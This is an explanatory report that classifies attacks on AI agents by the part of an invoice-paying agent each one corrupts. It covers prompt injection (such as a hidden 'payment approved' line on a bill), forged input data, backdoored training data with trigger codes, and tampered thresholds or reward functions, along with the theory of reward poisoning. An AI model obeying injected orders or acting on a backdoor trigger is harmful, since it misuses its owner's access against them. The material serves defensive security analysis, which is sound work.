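# A threat taxonomy for AI agents: prompt injection, input data poisoning, training data contamination and decision rule poisoning

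## AI agents and the four ways to attack them

An AI agent uses a trained model to read inputs, choose actions and carry them out through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service. Attacks on agents fall within adversarial machine learning, the study of how people can deliberately make learning systems fail and how to prevent it. The field predates today's agents; in 2004, researchers were already showing that spammers could evade filters trained on examples by adding innocent words to their messages. An agent has more parts to attack than a spam filter does. An attacker can hide instructions in the material the agent reads (prompt injection), give it false information (input data poisoning), corrupt the examples from which its model learns (training data contamination) or tamper with the rule that turns its assessments into actions (decision rule poisoning).

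Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, wrote to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that the term "agent" has no settled definition yet. It considered the common element to be a system that decides what actions to take and then takes them. NIST (2026) describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools.

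### The parts of an agent

An agent that pays a company's invoices is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what text comes next. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes how these models are usually trained. The developer pre-trains the model on text from across the internet, then fine-tunes it on a smaller set of ideal answers. Reinforcement learning often follows, adjusting the model to score higher on a reward function. Training produces a set of parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds to any input.

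The developer tells the model its job in a system prompt, a set of standing instructions ("check every invoice against a purchase order"), and the user adds a request ("pay this week's invoices"). The agent carries out the request with tools. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes retrieval tools, which collect information, from execution tools, which change something outside the agent by writing a file, sending an email or running a command. Many agents also keep a memory of earlier work. Retrieval means fetching documents or stored memories and placing them in the model's input. Typically the software turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and returns the documents whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

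An agent works in a loop. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a common pattern in which the model reasons about the current state, chooses a tool and its arguments, and reads the result, called an observation, before the next step. The model only proposes actions, and the surrounding program carries them out. *AgentSentry* (2026) represents these roles as separate functions. One maps everything in the model's context to a proposed action, while others, run by the program, update the agent's internal record and execute the action.

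An agent applies a rule to the model's proposals before it executes any of them. The rule can be very simple. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) formally defines an agent that takes whichever sequence of actions its model rates most probable. The rule can also include spending limits, lists of permitted tools and steps that need a person's approval. The invoice agent might pay any bill that its model rates at least 95% likely to be genuine and send the rest to a clerk.

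### One formula for the whole agent

Let D stand for the training data and θ for the parameters that training on D yields. Let s stand for the instructions from developer and user, and x for the data the agent reads: web pages, emails, tool results, stored memories. The model f, with parameters θ, turns s and x into an assessment, and the rule r turns the assessment into an action a:

a = r(f_θ(s, x))

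The result of each action is added to x for the next round, so an error at one step can carry into later ones. *AgentVisor* (2026) uses a similar notation but splits the inputs further, into the trusted system instruction, the user's query, outside content that may be untrustworthy, and a history of earlier tool calls. The first two correspond to s and the last two to x.

The formula separates s from x, but the model does not enforce that separation. Before the model reads them, the software joins the system prompt, user request and tool results into one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* explains that only special markers in that sequence show which part came from whom. David C contrasts this with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025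 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A programmer can send a database its commands and its data separately, so that it never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation because it only predicts the next token from the text so far.

The difference between s and x is authority. The authority of s comes from the people the agent works for, and text in x should count only so far as it helps with what they asked. That text can include legitimate instructions as well as facts. A web page may properly tell an agent to enter the code it has just received by email, and *RAISED* (2026) points out that an agent that ignored every instruction in tool results would fail at ordinary tasks.

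### Four classes, by the part they corrupt

Each class of attack changes a different term of the formula.

| Attack | What changes | The agent under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Part of x, an instruction i, acts as s | a = r(f_θ(s + i, x)) |
| Input data poisoning | x becomes false data x′ | a = r(f_θ(s, x′)) |
| Training data contamination | D becomes D′, and so θ becomes θ′ | a = r(f_θ′(s, x)) |
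| Decision rule poisoning | r becomes r′ | a = r′(f_θ(s, x)) |

Suppose a fraudster sends the invoice agent a bill for goods that nobody ordered, and the agent's rule is to pay a bill only if the chance that it is genuine is at least 95%. An uncompromised agent might estimate that chance at 30% and send the bill to the clerk, but any of the four attacks can get it paid.

In **prompt injection**, the model treats text in its input as an instruction. The fraudster prints a line in white type on the bill, saying that the payment is already approved and telling any software that reads it to release the payment. David C gives the example of a recruiter's screening system that follows an order a job applicant has hidden in a CV. Both injections are indirect because the attacker has no access to the agent and only writes something it will later read. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the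 user, so the developer's prompt is the s under attack and the user's words are the untrusted x.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) similarly defines the attack as putting instructions into the context of someone else's agent. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a definition that a computer can check. In one of its three models, an agent has a plan and some content to read. If any of the content parses as a tool call, the agent makes the call and postpones its planned step. The paper compares this agent with a reference agent that has the same plan but a parser that recognises nothing, so content can never trigger a call. Injection is anything the first agent does that the reference agent would not. A false price in the content could mislead both agents in the same way, which is a good reason to classify false data separately.

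**Input data poisoning.** The fraudster gets a forged entry into the supplier directory that the agent consults. The model finds the supplier listed and in good standing, and its estimate rises to 97%. The model reasons soundly from a false premise. A filter that searches incoming text for commands would miss this attack because x contains none. Kim and colleagues call this malicious data injection, and their examples include harmful software packages and false values for sensitive financial parameters.

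When an agent retrieves data from a knowledge base, an attacker can plant an entry there. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) defines this attack as adding an entry that a search on the target question returns and that makes the agent's output wrong. The entry needs both an embedding that gets it retrieved and content that causes the error. Attackers can also plant entries in an agent's stored memory. This is delayed prompt injection if the entry gives an order, and input data poisoning if it only records a falsehood.

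The term "data poisoning" can cause confusion here because Vassilev and colleagues reserve it for training data and list knowledge base poisoning under indirect prompt injection.

In **training data contamination**, the attacker corrupts the examples the model learns from. If the company fine-tunes its model on past invoices, an accomplice could add a few dozen fakes that all carry the same unusual reference code and the label "genuine". The model learns to associate the code with genuine invoices. It may perform as well as before on invoices without the code, but when the fraudster's invoice arrives with it, the model's estimate that the invoice is genuine jumps to 98%.

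This is a backdoor, a trained-in behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen cue, the trigger, appears in the input. f_θ′ gives nearly the same results as f_θ on ordinary x, but different results when x contains the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues note that the trigger must be rare in normal use, or users would notice the odd behaviour and become suspicious. Contamination can also work without a trigger, by simply making a model worse or slanting it on one subject. It doesn't always require an accomplice. Publishers of training sets often distribute lists of web addresses instead of the text itself, and an attacker may be able to buy some of those domains and change what they serve. Someone who can edit θ directly doesn't need to change D. Vassilev and colleagues call that model poisoning, which the formula shows is related to training data contamination but distinct from it.

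In **decision rule poisoning**, the attacker changes what the agent does with the model's assessment. The attacker leaves the model and data alone, so tests of the model would find nothing wrong. In the bill example, someone with access to the settings lowers the threshold for payment from 95% to 25%. The model still gives the fraudulent bill a 30% chance of being genuine, but the agent now pays it.

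"Decision rule poisoning" is not an established term in the literature, though several works describe something close to it. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) lists "logic corruption" as a form of poisoning. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) uses "objective function corruption" for tampering with an agent's goals or rewards. Its example is a security agent that learns from manipulated feedback to put speed before verification, until it treats approving suspicious logins as efficient. The most precise version comes from reinforcement learning, where the decision rule is a policy, a mapping from situations to actions that the agent derives from a reward function. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) studies an attacker who picks a target policy and then searches for the smallest change to the rewards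 that makes it the single best one, so that an agent that correctly optimises the altered rewards ends up with the attacker's policy.

Rewards are used during training, so poisoning a language model's reward changes θ and is hard to distinguish from training data contamination. Most cases can be classified by what the attacker edits: corrupted examples belong with D, a corrupted score with r. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) illustrates how close the terms are in practice. In a recommender system that learns from users' clicks, raising a teenager's recorded age falsifies the input, while a fake click falsifies the reward. Rules files are similarly hard to classify, because some agents read their owner's rules from a text file that reaches the model as part of s. An attacker who rewrites that file has changed the owner's own rule, whereas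 one who plants an order in a web page can only hope that the model mistakes it for the owner's rule.

### Acting with the owner's permissions

Anthropic contrasts deceiving a chatbot, which produces a bad answer, with deceiving an agent, which produces a bad action. A person may still doubt or ignore the answer, but an agent acts with whatever access its owner gave it, so an attacker who deceives it can use that access without a password. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because someone with less authority tricks it into using its authority on their behalf. David C concludes that a designer should assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

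*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from four other countries, describes a case in which a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then modify contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every recorded action. Meanwhile, other agents have come to rely on the procurement agent's output.

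Some actions are also hard to undo. Patlan and colleagues study agents that trade cryptocurrency, where nobody can reverse a completed transfer. If an agent has memory, an attack can also cause damage long after it happens. Anthropic describes false content that an agent saves during routine work and acts on later, long after the content has passed the checks on incoming material. Attackers have already turned deployed agents against their owners.

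### Threat models

Whether an agent is secure depends on which attackers it has to withstand. A threat model specifies what the defender wants to protect, the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows, and what the attacker can and cannot access.

*ConfGuard* (2026), a design for a monitor that watches over agents scheduling machine maintenance, spells out a threat model. The monitor must protect the maintenance decision, which the attacker wants to flip, either by suppressing a repair on a failing machine or by forcing the replacement of a healthy one. The attacker has two channels, one of which lets them add their own passages to the documents that the agent retrieves. They cannot reach the regression model, the data that calibrate it, the reference policy or the monitor's code. In the formula, the attacker can change x but not r. A good result for such a monitor therefore does not show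 that it resists decision rule poisoning, which the threat model rules out. This assumption is standard for such monitors, but it is the first thing to check in a real installation, because somebody there must have permission to edit the thresholds.

An attacker may know a rule without being able to change it. *ConfGuard* considers one attacker who sees only the agent's interface, and another who knows the thresholds and the reference policy and tunes the attack to them. Attacks of any class can also differ in the stage at which the attacker intervenes and in whether the attacker alters anything or only observes.

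The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, so the rate depends on the attacker's goal. If an agent stops and calls for a human, an attacker who wanted a false repair order has failed, but one who wanted to halt work has succeeded. *ConfGuard* treats halting work as a second goal. The rate also describes a single attempt, and attackers can often try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

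## How the table classifies an attack by knowledge, stage and activity

The four classes sort attacks by which part of the agent the attacker corrupts. Three axes describe the attacker: what they know about the agent, the stage at which they intervene, and whether they are passive or active. Placing the classes on these axes gives a table of threats that a defender can check an agent against.

All three axes come from earlier research, but no published work appears to combine them with exactly these four classes. The closest is a table in *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems that use language models. The table lists each threat's goal, target and required knowledge. It classifies poisoning of training data and retrieval databases as black-box attacks, and poisoning of the model itself as a white-box attack. It has no column for whether an attack is passive or active.

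### What the attacker knows

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, write an attacker's knowledge as a list of four things:

κ = (D, X, f, w)

D is the training data, X the set of features the model takes as input, f the learning algorithm with the objective it minimises, and w the resulting parameters (θ in the agent formula). A white-box attacker knows all four. The paper's black-box attacker knows only X and cannot query the model, so they substitute their own versions of the other three, which the paper marks with hats in κ̂ = (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ). They gather similar data, train a surrogate model on it, work out an attack against the surrogate and hope the attack transfers to the target.

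Attacks developed on a surrogate model often work on the target, which blurs the line between the table's categories of attacker knowledge. In experiments on handwritten digits, Android malware and photographs of faces, Demontis and colleagues found that attacks transfer better when the surrogate and the target are sensitive to the same changes in the input. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same problem for language models, where an attacker can develop a manipulative phrase on a model with downloadable weights, then use it on a closed model available only through its public interface.

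Definitions of white-box and grey-box attackers vary. De Cristofaro (2020), in *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning*, and Ma, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Trusted AI in Multi-agent Systems*, a survey of distributed learning, call an attacker white-box if they have some information about the model or its training data. Vassilev and colleagues reserve the term for attackers with full knowledge and call those with partial knowledge grey-box. An attacker who has seen only the training data is therefore white-box under the first definition and grey-box under the second. The table uses the second because attackers on agents often know one part of the system well and nothing about the others. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024), for instance, assumes an attacker who knows every detail of the malicious tools they add to an agent's toolkit, but nothing about the architecture, training data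 or parameters of its model.

For the agent a = r(f_θ(s, x)), a fuller list of what an attacker could know would be:

κ = (D, training method, θ, s, sources of x, r)

If an attacker either knows or does not know each of these six things, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible states of knowledge. One is white-box, one is black-box and the other 62 are grey-box. Two grey-box attackers may know entirely different things. For example, a stranger who has downloaded the open-weight model inside the invoice agent knows θ, while a clerk at the company may know only r.

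### When the attacker intervenes

*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) divides attacks between the training phase and the inference phase, in which the finished model handles new inputs. At inference, the attacker does not change the model but either causes wrong outputs or collects evidence about how it works. During training, an attacker who can read the data can build an imitation of the model, and one who can write to the data can corrupt the model.

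Vassilev and colleagues also use two stages, training and deployment, but they point out that in generative AI different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application. This is a good reason to make data gathering a separate stage. Someone who alters a web page before a developer copies it usually has no access to the training run, and the developer's own security does not protect the page. For an agent, data gathering also includes filling the databases it will consult once deployed.

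### Passive and active

The third axis, activity, comes from general computer security. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an active attack as an attempt to alter a system's resources or affect its operation. It defines a passive attack as an attempt to learn or use information from the system without affecting its resources, for example by wiretapping.

Machine learning researchers took up the distinction between passive and active attacks in work on privacy, especially in federated learning, where several participants train one model by exchanging parameter updates instead of data. Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, list an attack's mode, passive or active, separately from what the attacker can observe and what data they already hold. A passive participant studies the exchanged updates, while an active one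 also tampers with their own. De Cristofaro uses the table's three axes (access, phase and activity) for attacks that extract information, and compares the passive attacker to an "honest-but-curious" participant who follows the rules but tries to learn from whatever they see. Ma and colleagues apply the axes to sabotage as well. Their example of an active attacker is a participant who uploads bad parameters to degrade the shared model.

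Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Passive and active do not appear among these five dimensions. The attacker's capabilities give similar information in more detail, since they specify what the attacker can reach. For generative AI there are four:

- training data control, the power to insert or change training examples;
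- query access, the power to send the model inputs and see its answers;
- resource control, the power to change documents or web pages that the model will read;
- model control, the power to change its parameters.

### The table

The placements below follow from the definitions of the four classes and from published attacks. "Active" here has Shirey's sense of altering something.

| Attack | Least knowledge needed | Access needed | Possible stages | Activity | Effect on outputs |
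|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Black box | Query access or resource control | Deployment, or data gathering if the text is in reference documents | Active | The agent follows the attacker's order when it reads the text |
| Input data poisoning | Black box | Resource control | Deployment, or data gathering for reference data | Active | Wrong decisions wherever the agent relies on the false data |
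| Training data contamination | Black box | Training data control | Data gathering or training; a backdoor also needs its trigger at deployment | Active | Wrong assessments, either on inputs with the trigger or more widely |
| Decision rule poisoning | Grey box for a direct edit; black box if the agent learns its rule from feedback | Write access to the rule, or a way to give feedback | Training or deployment | Active | Assessments stay the same, but decisions change wherever the old and new rules differ |

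An attacker's knowledge of an agent is separate from their access to it. Someone who edits a public web page changes the input of every agent that reads it, and may know nothing about any of their models. An auditor with read-only access to an agent's code and weights may understand it fully but be unable to change it. The table gives the least knowledge an attack requires because this determines how many people could attempt it. White-box tests instead measure how much damage the best-informed attacker could do. Ma and colleagues cite one white-box poisoning attack with almost five times the success rate of a black-box one, though they add that it may be unrealistic in practice.

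Prompt injection needs the least knowledge. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), who introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*, note that it requires almost no knowledge of the model or control over the model. The attacker only has to guess that a language model will read the text and that the model has tools worth misusing. A direct injection requires only a user's ordinary access.

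An attacker who plants false data has to know or guess which sources the agent consults. This is often easy, since a company that pays invoices probably checks a supplier directory. If the agent uses a search system, the false entry must also come up in the search, but the survey *The Emerged Security and Privacy of LLM Agent* (2024) reports that PoisonedRAG, an attack on agents' knowledge databases, works whether or not the attacker knows the retriever's parameters.

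Published classifications disagree about training data contamination. *LLM in the Middle* treats it as black-box, while Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, conclude that persistent backdoors often require grey-box or white-box access. They disagree largely because Hossain and colleagues define these categories by both knowledge and access. Their white-box examples include backdoors in a model's weights, which require access to the weights. But an attacker can also insert a backdoor through the training data, and someone who buys a lapsed web domain to do this needs to know only that a training set includes its address. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) makes a similar point about research papers, in which the assumed access depends on the part of the agent under attack, not on the attacker's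 resources. Black-box is therefore the right table entry for the least knowledge the attack requires, although an attacker who knows how the developer filters the data has a better chance of getting bad examples through.

Decision rule poisoning is the only class that usually requires inside knowledge. To lower a threshold, an attacker must find where the owner keeps it and understand what the number does. This means knowing r, but the attacker needs no knowledge of D or θ. The exception is an agent that adjusts its own rule in response to feedback, since outsiders can poison its rewards without seeing the rule. Vassilev and colleagues do not include editing a threshold in their list of capabilities. The closest is source code control, which they list for predictive AI and which covers changes to the learning algorithm's code.

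**Stages.** An attacker can post an instruction or a false claim while the agent is running, or place it in a manual that the company loads into the agent's database before launch. The second case explains why classifications disagree about where to put the poisoning of retrieval databases. *LLM in the Middle* lists it among threats to development, while the NIST taxonomy lists it among attacks on deployed systems. The attacker can act at either stage, but the harm comes only when the agent reads the text.

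Contamination has to happen before the model learns from the data. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks, because they use a trigger, are the only attacks in the literature on predictive AI that require control of both the training data and the data the model later handles. An agent that keeps learning from its work goes through the stages repeatedly, so an invoice it reads today can become a training example next month.

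An attack's name can also suggest the wrong class. *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024) includes "virtual prompt injections", in which the attacker inserts instructions during a model's training and does not need to alter a prompt later. Under the formula, this is training data contamination because it changes D but not s or x.

Decision rule poisoning belongs to the training stage if it targets a reward function, and to the deployment stage if it targets a threshold, permission list or rules file.

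**Effects.** An attacker can use an injected order to request any action that the agent's tools and rule allow, even one unrelated to the task. False data gives the attacker less freedom because the agent still follows its owner's instructions, so it takes only actions the owner would have approved had the data been true. A fraudster can use a forged directory entry to get a bill paid, but not to make the agent delete its logs, unless some record would make deleting them seem proper.

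Training data contamination lasts longer than prompt injection or input data poisoning. Removing a web page or directory entry stops an injection or falsehood that the agent has not saved elsewhere, but deleting the bad training examples leaves θ′ unchanged until the developer retrains or repairs the model. The fault also affects every agent that uses the same model. Restoring the old rule normally ends decision rule poisoning at once, unless the bad rule was a reward function that the model has already learned from.

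### What "passive" can mean

All four classes are active in Shirey's sense, because each one changes a term of the formula and an attacker who changes something is active by definition. *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT* (2026) still uses the axis this way and lists data poisoning among active attacks. The column therefore has the same entry in every row and does not distinguish the classes.

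The axis does show what the table leaves out. Someone who only watches an agent can learn its habits, its users' secrets or facts about its training data, and none of the four classes covers this. Watching can also prepare for an attack that one of the classes does cover. Shirey notes that a passive attacker may be collecting data to analyse elsewhere before a second stage. For example, a supplier is passive while tracking which bills the invoice agent pays at once and which it delays. The supplier becomes active when they use what they have learned to write a false bill.

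Writers on prompt injection often use the same words differently, including "passive" and "active". Greshake and colleagues call a method passive if it leaves the malicious text on a website, in a social media post or in a code repository and relies on retrieval to bring it to the model. Active methods deliver the text, for example by email. *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks* similarly reserves "active injections" for attacks on a particular kind of system, such as an email program that contains a language model. *System Prompt Poisoning* (2025) applies the distinction to a model's standing instructions. An active attacker breaks in and alters an existing system prompt, while a passive attacker hides a malicious one in a software package and waits for people to install it.

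This distinction runs through every class:

| Attack | Planting material and waiting | Delivering it or editing directly |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | An order on a web page that the agent may visit | An order in an email to the agent |
| Input data poisoning | A false claim on a public site | A forged certificate sent with the bill |
| Training data contamination | A false page left for developers to copy | Fake examples that an insider adds to the data set |
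| Decision rule poisoning | A doctored rules file that users download | A changed threshold in the owner's settings |

Most training data contamination by outsiders belongs in the middle column, because the attacker cannot decide when a developer will collect the data. A change to a private threshold almost always belongs in the last column. For prompt injection and false input data, both routes are common. The difference matters for defence because a company can screen its incoming email but cannot control what strangers publish.

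*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) uses "passive" and "active" in yet another way, in a test of language models that draft industrial compliance documents. Its passive injections sit inside the source document, and its active ones come at the end of the prompt. The active injections succeeded 73.2% of the time and the passive ones 57.0%. The gap was especially wide for attempts to override the model's instructions, which succeeded 58% of the time when active and 37% when passive. These results show that an injection's position affects its success, but not that sending text works better than planting it, because an email that an agent opens with a tool would also reach the model as a document.

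Another possible meaning is whether the attacker gets feedback, seeing the result of each attempt and adjusting, or makes a single attempt without ever learning the result. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing risks to machine learning systems, treats feedback as a separate dimension. Its catalogue separates poisoning attacks that give the attacker feedback during training from those that give it only once the model is in service. Any of the four classes can occur with or without feedback, but how quickly feedback arrives differs greatly. A user who tries direct injections sees the reply in seconds, whereas someone who contaminates training data may wait months for the finished model. Feedback also makes repeated attempts more dangerous than the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ implies, because an attacker who learns from failures can raise p.

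### Activity is not a goal

Shirey's glossary defines active and passive attacks by what the attacker does to the system, although it introduces them as a way to characterise attacks "according to intent". The two categories are not goals, since attackers can do different things for the same purpose.

Nasr and colleagues tested passive and active attackers who all wanted to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. A random guess would be right half the time. In one federated learning experiment, a passive participant was right 72.2% of the time. An active participant altered the shared model so that it fitted the record worse. If another participant had trained on that record, their next updates abruptly corrected the error, which revealed that the record was in the training data. This raised the accuracy to 76.7%. An attacker who controlled the central server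 was right 79.2% of the time when passive, 82.1% when active, and 87.3% when active and also isolating one participant from the others.

Planting a web page and sending an email can also serve the same purpose, and so can attacks with and without feedback. Classifying an attack as passive or active in any of these senses therefore doesn't identify what the attacker wants.

Security researchers usually classify an attacker's goal as violating integrity, availability or confidentiality. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as making the system work against its intended objectives and produce what the attacker wants, and an availability violation as preventing others from getting timely and reliable use of it. They call breaches of confidentiality "privacy compromise", which includes leaks about the model as well as about people. For generative AI they add a fourth goal, misuse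 enablement, which means getting around the restrictions an owner has placed on a system.

A purely passive attacker, in Shirey's sense, can breach only confidentiality, because the other goals require changing how the system behaves. An active attacker can pursue any goal with any of the four classes of attack. For example, to steal suppliers' bank details from the invoice agent, a fraudster could inject an instruction to email the details, forge a record that lists the fraudster's address as the auditor's, train the model to attach the details to its replies when a trigger appears, or add an outside address to the list of permitted recipients.

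*JevAdvBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on automated decision services, covers two attacker goals in a system much like the invoice agent. The service carries out a model's confident answers and sends the rest to a person. One goal is to violate integrity, for example by getting a fraudulent claim approved. The other, "review load", is to lower the model's confidence in correct answers so that staff have to handle cases the service would normally settle itself. This resembles an availability attack because the service loses much of its use, although it keeps running. For both goals, the attacker has black-box access and can see the model's answers, probabilities and confidence.

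### One fraudulent invoice in a thousand

The four classes can affect an agent's other decisions differently. In an invented example, the invoice agent gives each invoice a risk score from 0 to 1, approves those below 0.3 and holds the rest for the clerk. Of 1,000 invoices, 950 score below 0.3, 30 score between 0.3 and 0.7, and 20 score above 0.7. The fraudster's invoice is one of the 30, with a score of 0.6. Without an attack, the agent approves 950 invoices and holds 50.

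| Attack | Score of the fraudulent bill | Other held bills approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 (held) | 0 | 950 |
| Input data poisoning: a forged supplier record | 0.2 | 0 | 951 |
| Prompt injection: an order printed on the bill | Whatever the order dictates | 0 to 49 | 951 to 1,000 |
| Contamination with a trigger | 0.1 | 0 | 951 |
| Contamination that lowers every score by 0.4 | 0.2 | 29 | 980 |
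| Decision rule poisoning: threshold raised to 0.7 | 0.6 | 29 | 980 |

The forged record alters one score because only one bill depends on it. If the same supplier had sent five of the held bills, the record might have altered all five scores.

The effect of the injection depends on whether the agent reads the bills together and on how the threshold is applied. An order on one bill cannot affect the others if the agent examines each bill separately, but if it reads the whole batch together, an order to approve everything could also affect the 49 other bills that it would have held. If ordinary program code compares the score with 0.3, the injection has to make the model report a low score, whereas if the model calls the payment tool, the injection can include an instruction to skip the comparison.

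Contamination without a trigger can have the same result as a change of rule. If the model lowers every score by δ and the threshold stays at 0.3, the agent approves every bill whose old score is below 0.3 + δ. With δ = 0.4, it approves the same 980 bills as an agent with an honest model and a threshold of 0.7.

Raising the threshold is the least selective of these attacks. To get one bill paid, the fraudster releases all 30 in the middle range, which shrinks the clerk's pile from 50 to 20, and the clerk may well notice. The other attacks can remove just that bill, leaving 49. Decision rule poisoning can also be selective, since an attacker who can write new rules as well as change the threshold could add an exception for one supplier and change a single decision. An attacker could also use the same access to block approvals. With the threshold at 0, no bill scores low enough for approval,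 and the clerk has to check all 1,000.

Different attacks can produce the same approvals, so counting them does not identify the class of attack. A better test is to restore one part of the formula at a time and rerun the fraudulent bill. If removing the printed order makes the agent hold the bill, the cause was prompt injection. If correcting the directory does, the cause was false data, and if restoring the original threshold does, the cause was the rule. Contamination is harder to confirm because the investigator needs a model trained on clean data for comparison. Rerunning last year's invoices through the suspect model would reveal contamination that lowers every score, but it would miss the backdoor, since none of those invoices carries the trigger.

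## Poisoned decision rules: theorems and demonstrations

An attacker can poison a decision rule by falsifying the rewards an agent learns it from, or by editing a rule the owner has written. Editing takes less work because a single change, such as lowering the invoice agent's threshold for payment, applies to every later bill, while an attacker who falsifies rewards has to keep doing so as the agent learns. Researchers have proved theorems about falsified rewards, mostly for agents much simpler than today's. The evidence on edited rules is mainly demonstrations.

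### Logic corruption and adversarial goal poisoning

Logic corruption is one of two older terms that overlap with decision rule poisoning. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), a NIST draft that the agency has since replaced, defines it as tampering with the learning algorithm, and so with the learning process and the model. *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (Oseni, Moustafa and colleagues, 2020) adds that the attacker must know the algorithm's internals, and describes logic corruption as the most advanced attack on training and difficult to defend against. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses the term for deliberate changes to a model's parameters or structure. Logic corruption can therefore include an altered reward function, but not an edited payment threshold, which leaves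 the learning algorithm and the model unchanged.

In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2018) uses "adversarial goal poisoning" for attacks that exploit a victim's measure of success without editing it. Despite the similar name, this is different from decision rule poisoning. The victim wants to maximise a quantity x but can only observe X, a noisy reading of x, and some cases are noisier than others. An opponent who knows this can steer the victim towards the noisy cases, where a high reading is often a fluke. Suppose the invoice agent's company chose suppliers by their share of on-time deliveries. A bad supplier could trade under a series of new names, each with two or three deliveries, and a few of them would have perfect records by luck.

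Manheim has a separate category, "goal co-option", for cases where an opponent controls a system that the victim runs on or relies on. One form is changing the victim's reward function, which counts as decision rule poisoning in this report. Manheim warns that slight changes may have no obvious effect until the system is in use.

### How false rewards change a policy

Theorists usually describe the learner's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the learner is in some state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The expected reward and the probability of each new state depend only on the current state and action. The learner starts without knowing the rewards or probabilities, and tries to find the policy, or choice of action for every state, with the highest total reward.

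The attacker intercepts the rewards. They have a target policy, written π†, that they want the learner to adopt, and they replace a true reward r with a false one, r̂, whenever it suits them. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, define the cost of the attack as the sum of the absolute changes over T episodes of H steps each:

C = Σₜ Σₕ |r − r̂|

This cost measures how far the attacker distorts the rewards, not what the attacker spends.

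In the simplest case there is one state and two actions, with true rewards of 1.0 and 0.6. The attacker wants the learner to choose the second action, so they subtract 0.5 whenever it chooses the first. The first action then appears to earn 0.5, which is less than the second earns. If the learner tries the first action 200 times in 10,000 steps, the attacker subtracts 200 × 0.5 = 100 in total, an average of 0.01 per step. The owner loses 0.4 on each of the other 9,800 steps, or 3,920 in all.

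This attack requires little total change to the rewards because the attacker never alters the reward for the action they want. Adding 0.5 to the second action's reward would also make that action look better, at 1.1 against 1.0, but the attacker would have to do this 9,800 times, for a total change of 4,900. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, explain that attackers leave the target actions alone for this reason. A successful attack makes the learner take those actions most of the time, so if the attacker altered their rewards, the total change would grow in proportion to T.

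The attack also depends on the learner learning well. The theorems assume a "no-regret" learner, whose mistakes shrink toward zero as a share of its steps. Under attack, the learner judges its mistakes by the false rewards, so it treats the truly better action as a mistake and chooses it less and less often. With the best standard algorithms, the number of mistakes grows roughly with the square root of T. In the two-action case, a run a hundred times longer, at 1,000,000 steps, would then include about 2,000 tries of the first action and raise the attack cost only tenfold, to about 1,000.

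### Which policies an attacker can impose cheaply

Rangi and colleagues prove that if every reward must stay between 0 and 1, an attacker who changes only rewards, and leaves those for target actions unchanged, cannot impose every target policy. Suppose the attacker wants a learner to turn left, for a total reward of 0.2, but turning right leads to a state where the learner earns 1.0. The attacker can cut the reward for turning right only to 0, so turning right is still better because of the 1.0 that follows. The attacker could cut the 1.0 too, but if the target policy passes through the same state in other episodes, it would have to do so repeatedly, even when the learner followed that policy.

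If rewards had no lower limit, a reward of −1 for turning right would be enough, and the attacker would have to intervene only when the learner turned right. Rangi and colleagues show that when rewards are unbounded, an attacker can impose any target policy using an amount of manipulation that grows roughly as √T. The same is true of bounded rewards if the attacker can also replace the learner's actions before they take effect.

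Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues go further and prove exactly which target policies an attacker can induce with little tampering in a linear Markov decision process, where the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state and action, and the transition probabilities have a similar linear form. For each process and target policy, they define ε* as the largest margin by which an attacker can make the target action look better than every alternative, counting future rewards, in all the states that the target policy visits. The attacker may choose new feature weights up to a fixed size, but must leave the rewards of the target actions in those states unchanged.

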